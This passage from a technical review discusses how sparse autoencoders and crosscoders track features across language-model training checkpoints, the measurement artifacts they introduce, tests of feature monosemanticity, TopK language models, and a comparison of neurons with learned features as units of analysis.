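Crosscoders don't remove every false change. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, but each appeared and vanished abruptly in a different part of training. Anyone who plotted just one of them would see what looked like the model suddenly learning something and later forgetting it. At every dictionary size they tried, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries split the concept among more features over the course of training. They rarely saw such splits, and mostly among features that are active very often. Subtle changes in the network may trigger the splits, but the number of features that appear and vanish depends on the dictionary size chosen for the crosscoder.

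The choice of checkpoints also matters. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. In the main version, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a version that began at step 256. From the second version alone, a reader would conclude that the readout hardly ever abandons a feature.

Sometimes the SAE fails just when the network itself changes. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues' SAEs had 612 active features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000. The model's loss kept falling, which suggests that the layer had not lost most of its concepts. Its activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the SAE could no longer describe them, so the number of active features was a very poor description of the change. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction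 damaged the model more than replacing them with their average. Giving the SAE ten times as much training added only one active feature.

Training one SAE on the finished model and applying it to every earlier checkpoint would keep each feature's number the same, but it would miss most features at the earliest checkpoints, even if the network already had them. An SAE detects each feature along a fixed direction, and the directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly at right angles. Features that had only rotated into place would therefore seem to have newly appeared.

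Studies that count features at each checkpoint should therefore also report how well the SAE or crosscoder reconstructs the network's activations there. If both the count and the reconstruction quality drop suddenly, that is a reason to suspect the SAE or crosscoder before concluding that the network has lost features. Similarity measures computed directly on the network's activations, such as Xu and colleagues' measure, and linear probes trained separately at each checkpoint provide further checks.

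### Whether features are cleaner than neurons

Researchers usually accept these complications because they expect each feature to respond to one concept. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They compared each unit's activations on texts about different concepts, such as world news and sport. A unit scores 0 if its activations follow the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, Gemma's own units averaged 0.405, compared with 0.621 for the features of a smaller SAE and 0.680 for those of a larger one. The SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets.

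Many features still responded to several concepts. For four parts of speech, about 38% of the most active units in Gemma were the same for all four, compared with about 18% in the smaller SAE.

The scoring somewhat favors SAEs, because a unit that is active for only one concept automatically gets a 1. A feature that is rarely active can therefore score perfectly. Gemma's units in this comparison are also components of the state between layers, as in Haider and colleagues' study of activation ranges, whereas a fair test for tracking would compare SAE features with MLP neurons.

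The benefit of using SAE features depended on how gently the researchers intervened. When they tried to remove a concept by weakening each activation according to how typical it was of that concept, SAE features gave a more precise result than Gemma's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40, which is no better than chance.

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, but this may not be the right goal, since much of what activations contain may not affect the network's predictions. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared this goal with preserving the model's predictions in seven language models, at eight checkpoints each. They split activations into components using four older mathematical methods rather than SAEs.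 They then learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each component, keeping the total weight as low as possible while preserving either the activations or the predictions.

Preserving the activations required 73.0% of the possible total weight, while preserving the predictions required 6.6%. The selection that preserved the predictions lowered accuracy by only 0.80 percentage points, although it reproduced the activations hardly better than their average would have. So a small part of the information in a layer can be enough for a prediction, and many entries in a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may represent information the prediction doesn't need.

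Despite its title, the study doesn't identify when a concept becomes sufficient. Bernas and colleagues note that they set no threshold for sufficiency and didn't track individual components across checkpoints. They also tested only one predicted token per text. Combining their selection method with a crosscoder, which does track features across checkpoints, would be a natural way to find when each concept becomes sufficient.

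### Building sparsity into the network

If the trouble comes from the second model, one solution is to do without it. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, put the TopK rule into the language model itself. At the end of each layer except the last two, only the $k$ largest values pass through:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} g(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

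Here $g$ is an ordinary activation function, and $k$ was 64 out of 1,024 or 2,048 values. The rule takes effect gradually over the first 20% of training because the models learned better that way.

The units here are again components of the state between layers, but the network can use only 64 of them for any token, which pushes training toward giving each one a meaning. Takahashi and colleagues found one that responded to the concept of work. They watched it form over several checkpoints, after which it had the same number in every layer. Strengthening it made the model write about work. A researcher can follow such a unit just by looking at the same number in the next checkpoint.

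The units in the sparse models were more selective than those near the output of an ordinary model, but still far from responding to one token each. Their average token entropy was between 6 and 7, equivalent to responding evenly to roughly 400 to 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens, compared with about 8 to 9, or 3,000 to 8,000 tokens, in the ordinary model. A unit that keeps the same number could still drift from one concept to another, as MLP neurons do, but the change would be in the network rather than in a separately trained dictionary.

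The method weakens the model. With 24 layers and 2,048 values per layer, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, an increase in loss of about 0.22 nats. The higher perplexity is about the same as that of an ordinary model half as wide. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 64.06% to 32.62%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the rule doesn't materially harm performance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The method also can't be applied to an already trained model, so it is better suited to experiments on how concepts form than to monitoring a large commercial run.

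### Choosing between neurons and features

Which unit is better depends on what the researcher needs from it:

| | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Every unit is known in advance, but a concept may be spread over many | Can find spread-out and unlisted concepts, but each dictionary misses some |
| Naming | Automatic with a word list, otherwise by inspection | By people or a language model, from the strongest examples |
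| Repeatability | Same units every time, though their labels may change | Units themselves vary with the seed, dictionary size and checkpoints |
| Causal testing | Directly in the network | Through an imperfect reconstruction |
| Cost | Minutes to about an hour per checkpoint in the image trackers | Hours on a large graphics card for two or three checkpoints |

The clearest advantage of learned features over neurons is that they can reveal concepts no one would have thought to list. Ge and colleagues, for example, found that features for the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" matter for verb agreement. Features are no easier to name than neurons, however, because their descriptions also usually come from the examples that activate them most strongly.

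Repeating a study is easier with neurons than with learned features, because a second researcher can always examine the same neuron, even if its label changes with the probing images. The second researcher may not have the same features to examine unless the first study published its trained dictionary. Publishing the dictionary doesn't show that its features are the right way to divide up the activations, and Paulo and Belrose suggest treating them as one useful description among many.

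In causal tests, the reconstruction error can be as large as the effect under study. Inserting Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders into the models mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats, but by about 0.35 in the worst cases. Removing the less persistent features in Pythia-410M raised it by only 0.14 nats. Researchers can subtract the error, as Stecher and colleagues did, but the model is still running on altered activations. Setting a neuron to zero requires no such correction.

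Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on an A100 graphics card. At that rate, 32 checkpoints would take more than five days on one card. A crosscoder also needs the activations from all its checkpoints at once, so it suits the study of a finished run. SAE-Track and neuron trackers can run alongside training.

Researchers could also track features and neurons together. If they trained a crosscoder on the activations of MLP neurons, each feature's direction at a checkpoint would show how much every neuron contributes to it. If a feature stayed stable while these contributions kept changing, that would be direct evidence that a concept had moved between neurons. If a feature faded while its neurons took on other concepts, that would suggest that the network had stopped representing the original concept, provided that the crosscoder still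 reconstructed the layer well and no similar feature had replaced the faded one.
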